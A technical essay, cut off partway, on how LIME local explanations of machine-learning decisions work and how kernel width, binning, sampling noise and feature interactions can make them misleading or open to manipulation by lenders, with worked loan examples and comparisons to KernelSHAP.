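# Can LIME-style local explanations mislead or be manipulated, and what follows for high-stakes decisions

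## How LIME explains a single decision

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a machine-learning model's decisions one at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) for black-box models, which people can query for outputs but whose workings are hidden or too complex to follow. LIME makes altered copies of a case, collects the model's output on each copy and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula's coefficients serve as the explanation. For a refused loan, they might be 0.5 for missed payments and 0.1 for income.

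Lenders, courts and hospitals use models in decisions that change people's lives. A list like this offers them, and the people they decide about, an explanation of the model's output. It is harder to tell whether the explanation gives the model's real reasons, and the answer depends largely on the details of the procedure.

### Why anyone wants one decision explained

Accuracy on data held back from training, the usual basis for trusting a model, can be a poor guide. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of the held-out posts right, largely because of a quirk of the dataset. LIME's explanation of a single prediction showed large weights on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism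 class.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, recall a more worrying case from medicine, in which a model that predicted pneumonia deaths assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was probably because hospitals had treated those patients fastest. A hospital that used the model to prioritize patients would have made asthmatics wait. Explanations of a few cases could have exposed the error before anyone deployed the model.

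Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. They illustrate the first with a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare that list with what she knows. Someone refused a loan, by contrast, wants to know the reasons for the refusal and to have some assurance that they are lawful. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation goes some way towards a right to such information, though Garreau and von Luxburg note a continuing debate over whether that part of it is legally binding.

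### The procedure, for a loan applicant

A hypothetical loan applicant has an income of $31,000 and missed two payments in the past year. The lender's model estimates her risk of default at 0.8, and the lender turns her down. The steps below follow the LIME package's default method for tabular data.

LIME first replaces the raw columns with interpretable features, which are either on or off. It divides each numerical column of the training data into four bins, each holding a quarter of the records. If the applicant's income falls in the bin from $28,000 to $41,000, the interpretable feature is "income is in this range". Every such feature is on for the applicant herself. The bins are used only in the explanation, and the black-box model still receives her income in dollars.

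The package next generates the perturbed points, which are altered copies of her record. By default it makes 5,000 records, the first of which is her own. For each column, it picks a bin at random, in proportion to how often that bin occurs in the training data, and then draws a value inside it. A perturbed point stays in the applicant's own income bin only about one time in four. With ten numerical columns, the typical perturbed point falls outside her bin on seven or eight of them. The package also draws each column independently, so it can produce a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Such points are off-distribution, meaning unlike the real cases the model is used on.

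The package then queries the model on every point, which is the slowest step. On a 2016 laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds, and one prediction of a large image network in about ten minutes.

LIME then weights each point by its closeness to the applicant, measured as the number of interpretable features that are still on. If nothing else has changed, a point whose income has fallen into the neighbouring bin is exactly as close as one whose income has dropped to the bottom of the scale.

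Finally, LIME fits the surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black-box model near this one case. The surrogate is usually linear (a constant plus one coefficient for each interpretable feature) and sparse, meaning it uses only a few features. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the features with the lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refitted the remaining features by ordinary least squares. The LIME package's documentation describes a different default, which is ridge regression on at most ten features. Ridge regression shrinks large coefficients without removing them. The user sees the coefficients in a bar chart, with positive bars for features that raise the score and negative bars for features that lower it.

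In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate that minimises a weighted squared error plus a penalty for complexity:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's record and $f$ is the black-box model. Each $z$ is a perturbed point in the form the model accepts, and $z'$ is the same point written in ones and zeros, with one digit for each interpretable feature. $G$ is the family of permitted surrogates, here linear models, and $g$ is one of them. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is large when $z$ is close to $x$. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ in the 2016 paper is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ features and infinite otherwise. The result, $\xi(x)$, is the explanation.

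The squared-error term measures local fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate agrees with the model in the region it is meant to describe. The package reports local fidelity as an R² value with every explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing users such an estimate because a model that is highly nonlinear even near the case may have no faithful linear explanation.

### A worked example

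Suppose the applicant's record has only two interpretable features, "two or more missed payments" and "income between $28,000 and $41,000", and the model's score depends only on these. LIME can then generate four kinds of perturbed point. The weights below follow from the package's default settings.

| Missed payments kept | Income range kept | Model's score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 0.8 | 1.00 |
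| no | yes | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| yes | no | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| no | no | 0.2 | 0.41 |

The surrogate has the form $g(z') = b_0 + b_1 z'_1 + b_2 z'_2$. With both features off, it has to give 0.2, so $b_0 = 0.2$. Turning on missed payments alone raises the score to 0.7, so $b_1 = 0.5$. Turning on the income range alone raises it to 0.3, so $b_2 = 0.1$. These coefficients also match the remaining row, since 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8, which is the model's score for the applicant.

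So the explanation attributes 0.5 to the missed payments and 0.1 to the income range. Because the surrogate matches all four rows exactly, the squared error is zero whatever the weights are, and no other coefficients achieve that. The table could have had any positive numbers in its last column. (The ridge penalty in the package would pull both coefficients very slightly towards zero, but with 5,000 points the effect is negligible.)

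A linear surrogate can fit every row in this example because the effects of the two features add up. Removing the missed payments lowers the score by 0.5 whether or not the income range is present. In real models, effects often don't add up this way. For example, a low income might matter only for people who have also missed payments. No linear surrogate can then fit every row, and the row weights determine which rows it fits best.

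### What the default kernel width is

The setting that governs the weights is the kernel width, also called the bandwidth. It decides how quickly perturbed points lose weight as they differ more from the case. The 2016 paper gives the weight as

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the width. The package takes the square root of this expression, which halves the exponent. It also supplies a default width, and here the literature disagrees with the code. Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, a copy of the module for tabular data, sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and Snyk's *How to use lime* reproduces the same line from the official repository. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* puts the 0.75 inside the square root. An earlier analysis by the same two researchers, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020),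 has no square root at all.

The table works out what each version implies for a dataset with ten columns, using the package's form of the weight.

| Where stated | Default width for $d$ columns | Width at $d = 10$ | Weight of a point with every feature off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME code | $0.75\sqrt{d}$ | 2.37 | 0.41 |
| *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* | $\sqrt{0.75\,d}$ | 2.74 | 0.51 |
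| *Explaining the Explainer* | $0.75\,d$ | 7.50 | 0.91 |

Anyone who rebuilds LIME from a paper may therefore weight the points differently from someone who installs the package, and on models less tidy than the one in the example, this can change the coefficients. The width in the code grows with the square root of the number of columns, so the last figure in its row is 0.41 however many columns the dataset has. A perturbed point that shares nothing with the applicant still counts about two-fifths as much as her own record, so the weighting is only loosely local.

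### Text, images and KernelSHAP

For text, the interpretable features are the words in the document, and LIME makes perturbed points by deleting some of them. An April 2016 post on the method, *LIME*, lists variants of the sentence "I hate this movie", such as "I hate movie" and "I movie". In another example from the post, a classifier gives a newsgroup message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. The coefficients for "Host" and "NNTP" are 0.14 and 0.12, so deleting both words should lower the probability to about 0.31, which a reader can check by running the classifier on the shortened message.

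The text version measures closeness by cosine distance, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) points out that the weights depend only on how many words are missing, so deleting "not" lowers a sentence's weight exactly as much as deleting "the". The default width in the code is 25, which is equivalent to 0.25 because the code multiplies the distance by 100.

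With images, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and greys some of them out. The choice of features limits what an explanation can express, whatever the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. No set of patches can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole image.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, is LIME's closest relative. It too fits a weighted linear model to perturbed points, and it differs mainly in where the weights come from. Their origin is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. Each player receives the average of what he adds when he joins, taken over every order in which the team could have assembled. Here the features are the players and the model's score is the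 winnings. Lundberg and Lee prove that a weighted regression recovers these values if it drops the complexity penalty and gives a point with $|z'|$ of its $M$ features present the weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

KernelSHAP gives its heaviest weights to points that keep nearly all features or almost none. With four features, a point that keeps one or three weighs 0.25, and a point that keeps two weighs 0.125. LIME's weights only fall as features drop out. KernelSHAP's formula gives infinite weight to points that keep all features or none, which forces the constant and the coefficients to add up exactly to the model's score for the case. LIME does not guarantee this, and Lundberg and Lee describe its choice of weights and penalty as heuristic.

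KernelSHAP doesn't use bins either. It replaces an absent feature with typical values from background data. In practice it usually treats the features as independent, so it too queries the model on combinations of values that no real applicant would have.

For the loan applicant, the two methods agree. The missed payments add 0.5 whichever feature comes first, so their Shapley value is 0.5, and the income range's is 0.1. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the Shapley weights with LIME's on non-linear models and found that the choice of weights significantly changed how much credit each feature received.

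### How widely people use it

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers citing the original LIME paper by 21 January 2025. Their survey lists 48 techniques that modify or extend LIME, including versions for heart signals, music, graphs and survival analysis. Ecosyste.ms' *lime* recorded 217,407 downloads of the package from the main Python repository in one month of 2025, and no changes to its code over a full year. Downloads include automated installations, and citations measure academic attention, so neither figure measures how many lenders or hospitals show LIME explanations to the people they decide about.

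The survey tags 23 of the 48 techniques as attempts to improve fidelity and 20 as attempts to improve stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when someone reruns it or alters the case slightly. The remaining tags cover locality, ease of interpretation and speed.

### Misleading and manipulated explanations

All five of those categories describe accidental failures. An analyst at an honest lender can run LIME with its default settings and get a list of reasons that gives a false picture of the model. Garreau and von Luxburg show that this can happen with models that divide the data into boxes, as decision trees do.

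LIME's explanations could also be manipulated. A lender might use a model that rejects people by race, or by another sensitive feature that is unlawful or unfair to use, and arrange for the explanation to show a harmless feature instead.

Judging the risk of accidental error takes different evidence from judging the risk of manipulation. For accidental error, we need to know how often explanations of ordinary models are wrong and by how much, and an average over many cases is a reasonable measure. An average is little help with manipulation, because someone who wants to mislead can choose the model and perhaps the settings too. We need to know how much that person can hide and whether anyone would notice. The remedies also differ. A variant of LIME that returns the same list on every run solves the problem of unstable explanations for an honest analyst, but it doesn't stop a manipulator from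 producing a misleading list that is just as stable.

The choice of perturbed points can mislead an honest analyst, and a dishonest lender can exploit the same choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists adversarial manipulation alongside unrealistic perturbed points and disagreement between methods, and traces many of these failures to mathematical choices that users rarely see.

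It also matters who runs LIME. In the 2016 examples, the person reading the explanation wants to find faults in the model. A lender answering a complaint would prefer that there were none, and it may well control the model, the training data and the computer that runs LIME.

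## What LIME's coefficients measure, and how easily they change

An explanation method should work on linear models before anyone relies on it for more complex ones. Linear models need no explaining because each coefficient is the amount by which the output changes when one input rises by one unit. *Explaining the Explainer*, by Garreau and von Luxburg, derives what LIME returns for these models. LIME generally finds the right features, but the size of each coefficient it returns, and sometimes the sign, depends on LIME's settings as well as on the model.

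### The theorem for linear models

The version of LIME in this analysis is slightly simpler than the package. It has no ridge penalty, and it assumes normally distributed data with the same spread in every column. It also weights perturbed points by their ordinary distance from the case, where the package counts the features that have changed. Suppose the model is $f(x) = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b$. As the number of perturbed points grows, the surrogate's coefficient on feature $j$ settles at

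$$\beta_j = a_j \cdot \frac{-\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)}$$

Here $a_j$ is the model's slope (partial derivative) for the feature, and $\alpha_j$ is the weighted share of perturbed points that stay in the case's own bin. The term $\theta_j$ is proportional to how much denser the weighted points are at the bin's upper edge than at its lower edge.

The fraction equals the feature's weighted average among points inside the case's bin, minus its weighted average among points outside. So the coefficient on "income is between $28,000 and $41,000" reflects the difference between perturbed points in that range and those outside it, not the effect of an extra dollar.

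LIME correctly gives a coefficient of zero to any feature the model ignores, since that feature's slope is zero. For the features the model does use, the coefficients are proportional to the slopes, but each feature has its own constant of proportionality, which depends on the kernel width, the bin edges and the case's position in the data.

Garreau and von Luxburg applied LIME to the model $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, using data with ten features. At a kernel width of 1, LIME's coefficients for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are about 11.4 and -4.1, and the other eight are zero apart from sampling noise. The model depends equally on $x_1$ and $x_2$, but a user looking at a bar chart of the coefficients would think $x_1$ mattered nearly three times as much. When the researchers reduced the width to 0.53, $x_2$ disappeared from the explanation but $x_1$ kept a nonzero coefficient, so the width was not simply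 too small for LIME to work.

### How a feature vanishes

The weights pull the centre of the perturbed points away from the average of the data and towards the case. If the data have mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the case has the value $\xi_j$ and the width is $\nu$, the weighted points centre on

$$\tilde\mu_j = \frac{\nu^2\mu_j + \sigma^2\xi_j}{\nu^2+\sigma^2}$$

When this centre falls exactly on the midpoint of the case's bin, the averages inside and outside the bin are equal, so the coefficient is zero however steep the model's slope. This can happen only if the midpoint lies between the mean of the data and the case's value.

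For example, if a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a case with a value of 0.5 falls in the quartile bin from 0 to about 0.67. If the model's slope is 10, the theorem gives the following coefficients.

| Kernel width | Average inside the bin | Average outside the bin | Coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.46 | -1.14 |

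Raising this feature always raises the model's output, but at a width of 0.5 the coefficient is negative. The coefficient compares averages, and its sign is correct for that comparison because the weighted points outside the bin mostly have higher values than the points inside it. A user who takes the negative coefficient to mean that high values lower the output will misread the direction of the feature's effect.

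### Why the surrogate's error does not shrink to zero

Sampling more perturbed points reduces the random error in the coefficients, but it doesn't make the surrogate's prediction for the case match the model's. The surrogate's inputs are only on or off, so it gives the same output for every case in the same bins. In the linear setting, that output is the weighted average of the model's predictions for the perturbed points in those bins.

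An applicant who earns $29,000 and one who earns $40,000 therefore receive the same surrogate score if their other bins match, even if the model scores them differently. Garreau and von Luxburg repeated their two-feature experiment 100 times, and the surrogate's errors clustered around the nonzero value the researchers had predicted. They suggest treating the size of this error as a hint of how reliable the explanation is.

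Few lenders would need LIME to explain a linear model. The argument for studying one is that if LIME has faults there, it will probably do worse on complicated models. The predictions also roughly held for a nonlinear model of Boston house prices at a width of 1.

### What survives under the default settings

The theorem does not apply directly to the package, which uses different weights. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the package's weights for any model with bounded output. With many perturbed points, and ignoring the ridge penalty, their formula for a coefficient is the model's weighted average output when the feature stays in the case's bin minus its weighted average output when the feature leaves the bin. The other columns vary at random in both averages.

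Because the default weighting is only loosely local, the explanation is close to a comparison of plain averages over randomly assembled records.

LIME gives a coefficient of zero to any feature the model ignores, whatever the model's form. The explanation for a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. If a model's output changes only slightly at every input, the coefficients can change only by a limited amount.

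For linear models, the kernel width doesn't affect the package's coefficients. Choosing the width therefore can't make a feature of $10x_1 - 10x_2$ vanish, as it could in the earlier paper, but changing the number of bins can. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between -10 and 10, and the case has a value of 1. With four bins, the case's bin is centred on 2.5 and the centres of the other three average -0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the slope. With five bins, the case's bin is centred on 0 and the centres of the other four also average 0, so the coefficient is zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran this comparison on a ten-column linear model, changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

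KernelSHAP can also miss a feature that the model relies on. For a linear model, its coefficient for a feature is the slope multiplied by the difference between the case's value and the feature's average. A case exactly at the average therefore gets zero, however much the model relies on that feature. Users at least know that the comparison is with the average, whereas LIME's comparison depends on bin edges that few users will think about.

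For nonlinear models, LIME's kernel width matters again under the default weights. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel regressor, a smooth nonlinear model, on wine data and found that one feature's coefficient changed sign as they varied LIME's kernel width. They consider the default width reasonable because it avoids the small values at which coefficients vanish or change sign.

Decision trees cause another problem, because LIME measures closeness by counting matching bins. Garreau and von Luxburg fitted a tree with two inputs to a function that was flat except for one bump. They then explained cases far from the bump that shared its bin on the first input. LIME gave the first input a large positive coefficient, even though the model was flat around these cases. When LIME varied the second input at random, some perturbed points landed on the bump, which could only happen when the first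 input stayed in its bin. The effect should be weaker with many inputs, because such alignments are then rarer.

### Text

The results for text are more favourable. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* covers linear models that use TF-IDF values, which are high for words that appear often in one document but rarely in the others. For these models, LIME's coefficient on a word is about 1.36 times the product of the model's coefficient and the word's TF-IDF value. The factor is above 1 because the TF-IDF transform rescales each document's vector to a fixed length, so deleting some words raises the values of those that remain. The derivation assumes a very large kernel width, but experiments at the default width matched the formula well.

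The same analysis includes a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a review with all three words, LIME gives all three high coefficients and the rest nearly zero. The analysis presents this as a success because these are the words in the tree. But deleting "about" from this review changes nothing, because "food" is enough to produce a 1. "About" gets a high coefficient because deleting it can change the output in perturbed copies where "food" is missing. The explanation is therefore helpful for learning which words the model can use, but a poor guide to which single deletion would change the result.

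Changing the kernel width can also reverse the sign of a word's coefficient in text explanations. For one document, the coefficient on "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default width on this scale is 0.25.

### When features interact

The loan example shows how a coefficient's sign can reverse in a model with only two features. In the original version, the effects of missed payments and income were additive, so the weights did not affect the coefficients. In the new version, the model gives a default risk of 0.7 instead of 0.2 when neither feature is present, and its other outputs stay the same.

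| Missed payments kept | Income range kept | Model's score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 0.8 | 1 |
| no | yes | 0.3 | $q$ |
| yes | no | 0.7 | $q$ |
| no | no | 0.7 | $q^2$ |

Each feature that changes multiplies a point's weight by $q$, which is close to 0 for a very small kernel width and close to 1 for a very large one.

In this model, the effect of income depends on the payment record. If the record includes missed payments, moving income out of its range lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.7. Without missed payments, the same change raises the risk from 0.3 to 0.7. The effect of having income in its range is therefore 0.1 in the first case and -0.4 in the second, and a linear surrogate has to average them because it has only one coefficient for income.

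Because the weights multiply across features, the averages are easy to calculate. With income kept in its range, the weighted average score is $(0.8 + 0.3q)/(1+q)$. With income moved, it is 0.7 whatever the weights. The income coefficient is the difference:

$$b_2 = \frac{0.8+0.3q}{1+q} - 0.7 = 0.1 - \frac{0.5q}{1+q}$$

The same calculation gives $b_1 = 0.5/(1+q)$ for missed payments. The next table shows both coefficients and R², the share of the weighted variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces.

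| Kernel width | $q$ | Missed payments | Income range | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 1.06 (package default) | 0.64 | 0.30 | -0.10 | 0.63 |
| very large | 1.00 | 0.25 | -0.15 | 0.58 |

At the default width, the explanation counts the applicant's income in her favour, but moving her income out of its range, with everything else the same, would have lowered her risk score. At a width of 0.60, income disappears from the explanation, though an analyst might find the R² of 0.80 acceptable.

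The table counts each kind of perturbed point once. If both columns have quartile bins, a perturbed point falls outside the applicant's bin three times as often as inside it, which has the same effect as tripling $q$. At the default width, the income coefficient falls to -0.23 and the missed-payments coefficient to 0.17, so the largest bar in the explanation is for income and has the wrong sign for this applicant.

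The error in this example comes from reading an average over many hypothetical applicants as a description of this applicant. Every query returned the model's true score, and nothing random affected the result.

### Why a smaller width is not a simple cure

In the loan example, a smaller width makes LIME's coefficients more accurate. As $q$ approaches zero, they approach 0.5 and 0.1, the exact effects of changing one feature at a time. This seems to support always making LIME as local as possible.

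With more columns, fewer of LIME's perturbed points fall near the applicant. If there are ten columns with quartile bins, a randomly drawn record matches the applicant's bins on at least nine of them about three times in 100,000. A run of 5,000 perturbed points therefore contains on average 0.15 such records, apart from the applicant's own. A small kernel width removes almost all the weight from points that match on fewer columns, so the surrogate has almost no data to fit, and the ridge penalty pushes its coefficients towards zero.

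Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, documented this failure on a random forest trained on wine data, with LIME's binning turned off. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. Between widths of 0.75 and 100, the feature ranking changed. In the two cases they plotted, the surrogate accounted for at most about 60% of the variation in the model's output.

A proposed remedy, s-LIME ("smoothed LIME"), lets features take values between on and off. For an image, it can darken a patch slightly where LIME would replace it completely. For tabular data, it adds small random changes to the original values. The width sets how far the sampled points spread from the case, and all points count equally, so there are always enough of them nearby. As the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the model's slopes at the case.

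Gaudel and colleagues tested LIME and s-LIME on models whose important features they knew, choosing the width that gave each method its best average R². On a logistic regression trained on Compas, a dataset about criminal defendants, LIME's explanations included an average of 52% of the important features, while s-LIME's included all of them. The average R² was 0.42 for LIME and 1.00 for s-LIME. On a neural network with one hidden layer, trained on the same data, it was 0.31 for LIME and 0.79 for s-LIME.

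Models built from decision trees gained little. The average R² for a random forest on the Compas data was 0.30 with either method. A tree divides the input space into boxes and its output is constant within each one, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and a very local explanation is a list of zeros. This matters for lending, where tree-based models are common. The method also can't handle text, because a word is either present or absent.

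The best width also varied between cases. For three cases explained on one deep network, R² was highest at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02 respectively. Gaudel and colleagues recommend using R² to guide the choice of width, because it tended to peak where the explanation recovered the most important features. That is useful evidence for models like theirs, but the loan example shows why a fairly high R² doesn't guarantee that any one coefficient is right.

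### Rerunning LIME on the same case

LIME draws its perturbed points at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different explanations. A rough calculation shows how large the differences are. Suppose the surrogate typically misses the model's output by 0.2. With 5,000 equally weighted points and each feature on a quarter of the time, the standard error of a coefficient is

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{5000 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}} \approx 0.0065$$

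This much noise hardly changes a coefficient of 0.3, but it can easily swap the ranks of two features whose coefficients differ by less than about 0.01, and one of them may drop off a short list of top features. Halving the noise takes four times as many queries. A smaller kernel width increases the noise because fewer points get substantial weight.

Theorems guarantee that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of sampled points grows, but they give little help in choosing how many to use. In the analysis of LIME for text, the number sufficient for the guarantee grows with $e^{10/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, that factor alone is about $10^{69}$. In practice, coefficients computed from 5,000 points are far more stable than this worst-case bound implies.

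Researchers often measure stability across reruns with the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of ten with eight features in common score 0.67, and two with nine in common score 0.82. The index ignores coefficients, so two runs can score 1 even if a feature's coefficient is positive in one and negative in the other. In *Statistical Stability Indices for LIME*, Visani and colleagues (2021) separately measure whether the same features appear across reruns and whether their coefficients are similar.

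In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* (presented in 2025, published in 2026), Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene trained four models to recognise attacks in network traffic and explained each prediction 30 times, with 5,000 perturbed points per run. They also replaced the linear surrogate with a decision tree or a random forest and drew the perturbed points from five different distributions.

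The linear surrogate sometimes fitted very badly. Its R² was 0.047 for XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, when the points came from a normal distribution. The decision-tree surrogate had an R² of nearly 1 with the same distribution, but when it explained a decision-tree model, the overlap between its top-ten lists (the Jaccard index) averaged only 0.71. The highest index, 0.99, came from using a decision-tree surrogate to explain a nearest-neighbour model, with points from a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of large values.

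These results show that a close fit and a stable list don't necessarily go together. They are weaker evidence of how often LIME is unstable in general, because the experiment explained only three cases per model. The near-perfect fits also need careful interpretation, because a decision tree with enough branches can reproduce every point it was fitted to. An R² of 1 is much stronger evidence of a good fit when it is measured on points that weren't used to fit the tree.

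### Methods for reducing the noise

S-LIME, which Zhou, Hooker and Wang introduced in 2021, uses a statistical test to decide when to stop sampling. According to Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, it adds perturbed points until the explanation reaches the desired consistency, which requires extra queries. S-LIME is unrelated to the smoothed s-LIME of 2022.

Two methods from 2021 apply Bayesian statistics to LIME. BayLIME combines the sampled results with prior knowledge about the features. This makes the coefficients more stable, but part of the explanation then comes from the prior and not from the model. BayesLIME reports an interval around each coefficient to show how uncertain it is.

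GLIME (2023) builds LIME's weighting into the sampling of nearby points, so it wastes few queries. LIME itself draws points widely and then gives most of them tiny weights. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene describe GLIME's explanations as nearly identical from run to run, with a much better fit than LIME's.

OptiLIME, by Visani and colleagues, adjusts the kernel width. As Gaudel and colleagues summarise it, larger widths make explanations more stable, and the method looks for the best compromise between stability and fit. But increasing the width can also change the explanation itself, which a stability score doesn't measure. In the loan example, increasing the width from 0.50 to the default changes the sign of the income coefficient.

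An analyst can also fix the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random draws. This makes every rerun identical, which hides the sampling error without reducing it.

### Small changes to the case

Two applicants who are nearly alike and get nearly the same prediction should presumably also get similar explanations. A common measure of this kind of stability divides the difference between two explanations by the difference between the cases, and takes the largest ratio among nearby cases.

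Garreau and von Luxburg show that default LIME gives the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, to all cases whose features fall in the same bins. An applicant who earns $28,500 and one who earns $40,500 share an income bin, so they get the same explanation if their other features also fall in the same bins. If the second applicant's income rises to $41,500, it enters the next bin and her explanation can change abruptly.

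For the earlier feature, spread evenly between -10 and 10, LIME's coefficient changes abruptly at 0. With four bins and a linear model, it jumps from -3.33 times the model's slope for a case just below 0 to 3.33 times the slope for a case just above. The explanation's sign reverses even though the model's output barely changes. KernelSHAP's coefficient for the same model would change only slightly. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that jumps at bin edges could account for the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018).

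An abrupt change in an explanation can be accurate. If a lender's model has a sharp cutoff at an income of $41,000, a faithful explanation should change there too. Identical explanations across a bin are misleading if the model behaves differently at the bin's two ends. To judge a change in an explanation, reviewers need to check whether the model's behavior changes as well.

Knab and colleagues also count changes in the underlying model as a source of instability. They point out that a person who sees an explanation change may not know what caused it. Rerunning LIME on exactly the same case isolates the sampling noise, and changing the bins or the kernel width for that case isolates the effect of the settings.

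### Stable explanations that are wrong

LIME's settings can change a coefficient even when there is no sampling noise. Suppose two honest analysts explain the revised loan model with unlimited perturbed points, counting each kind equally. One uses a width of 0.50 and gets an income coefficient of 0.04 on every run, while the other uses the default width and always gets -0.10. They would disagree about whether the applicant's income counted for or against her.

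At a width of 0.60, the income coefficient converges to zero as more points are sampled, even though the model uses income throughout. An interval that reflected only sampling error would narrow around zero, so adding points would make it seem more certain that income doesn't matter.

Comparing results across several kernel widths and numbers of bins is a better check than repeating one setting many times. If a coefficient keeps its sign across the settings, the user has more reason to believe it, although all the settings could share an error. If the sign reverses, the features probably interact or the model's output curves sharply near the case, and a single coefficient can't describe how the model behaves there.

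Querying the model directly is often a simpler way to answer a specific question. The lender can move the applicant's income out of its range, leave everything else unchanged and run the model once. The risk score falls from 0.8 to 0.7, and this result doesn't depend on a kernel width.

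## Why a local explanation does not describe the whole model

A direct query shows what one change would do to one applicant's score. Regulators often want to know something broader, such as whether a lender's model uses postcode at all, and one or two LIME explanations are not a reliable way to find out. When they introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a feature can matter across the whole dataset but not near a particular case, or the reverse. The conclusions an explanation supports therefore depend on the region it describes, which LIME doesn't report.

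### A region and a rule

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$, where $R_x$ is a region containing the case $x$ and $g_x$ is a simple rule that predicts the model's decision for any case in that region. For a loan applicant, the region might be "income between $28,000 and $41,000" and the rule "refuse anyone with two or more missed payments".

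For a rule and its region, the local loss $L$ is the share of real cases in the region on which the rule and the model disagree. The local mass $\Lambda$ is the share of all real cases that fall in the region.

$$L = \Pr\big[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\big], \qquad \Lambda = \Pr\big[x' \in R_x\big]$$

Here $f$ is the black-box model and $x'$ is a case drawn at random from the people the model is used on. If a quarter of applicants earn between $28,000 and $41,000, and the rule gets 5% of them wrong, the local mass is 0.25 and the local loss is 0.05. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg grade a whole method by the share of cases whose local loss exceeds a chosen threshold. An average loss would not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

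Local loss counts only real cases, while LIME computes the R² in its output on perturbed points, many of which are off-distribution. A surrogate can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other.

LIME fits the definition loosely, because its weights shrink with distance but never reach zero, so its region has no edge. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat it as giving a linear rule for some area near the case, much like methods that report the model's slopes at the case. They leave out SHAP (the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP) because it is unclear what region or rule a set of Shapley values describes.

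### Small regions and large ones

A rule can always have a local loss of zero if its region contains only the applicant, but the rule "refuse" would then only repeat the decision she already knows. At the other extreme, a simple rule with a low loss over all applicants could replace the model. Useful explanations lie somewhere between, and the definition doesn't specify an ideal local mass.

In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) show that a feature's apparent effect can change sign with the size of the region being explained. They trained a neural network on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, then fitted simple linear classifiers to the network's decisions inside circles of different sizes around one case. The coefficient on the first feature was positive in the widest circle. It was negative in smaller circles, where the fit was better.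 When they fitted 500 linear classifiers at each radius, on fresh samples, the average coefficient also moved from negative to positive as the circle grew, so the change was not sampling noise.

Both signs are correct, since each coefficient describes its own circle. A user who sees only one coefficient, without its circle, can't tell which region it describes. Poyiadzi and colleagues propose showing users a range of regions. A more complex surrogate can also cover a wide region accurately, but a deep decision tree may be too hard to follow to count as an explanation.

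### The three spheres

With many features, there may be no medium-sized region that does well on both counts, although it is reasonable to hope for one with two features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove this possibility with an artificial example in which the data lie on three closely spaced concentric spheres, with a third of the cases on each. The model approves every case on the inner and outer spheres and refuses every case on the middle one. In two dimensions, the spheres are rings.

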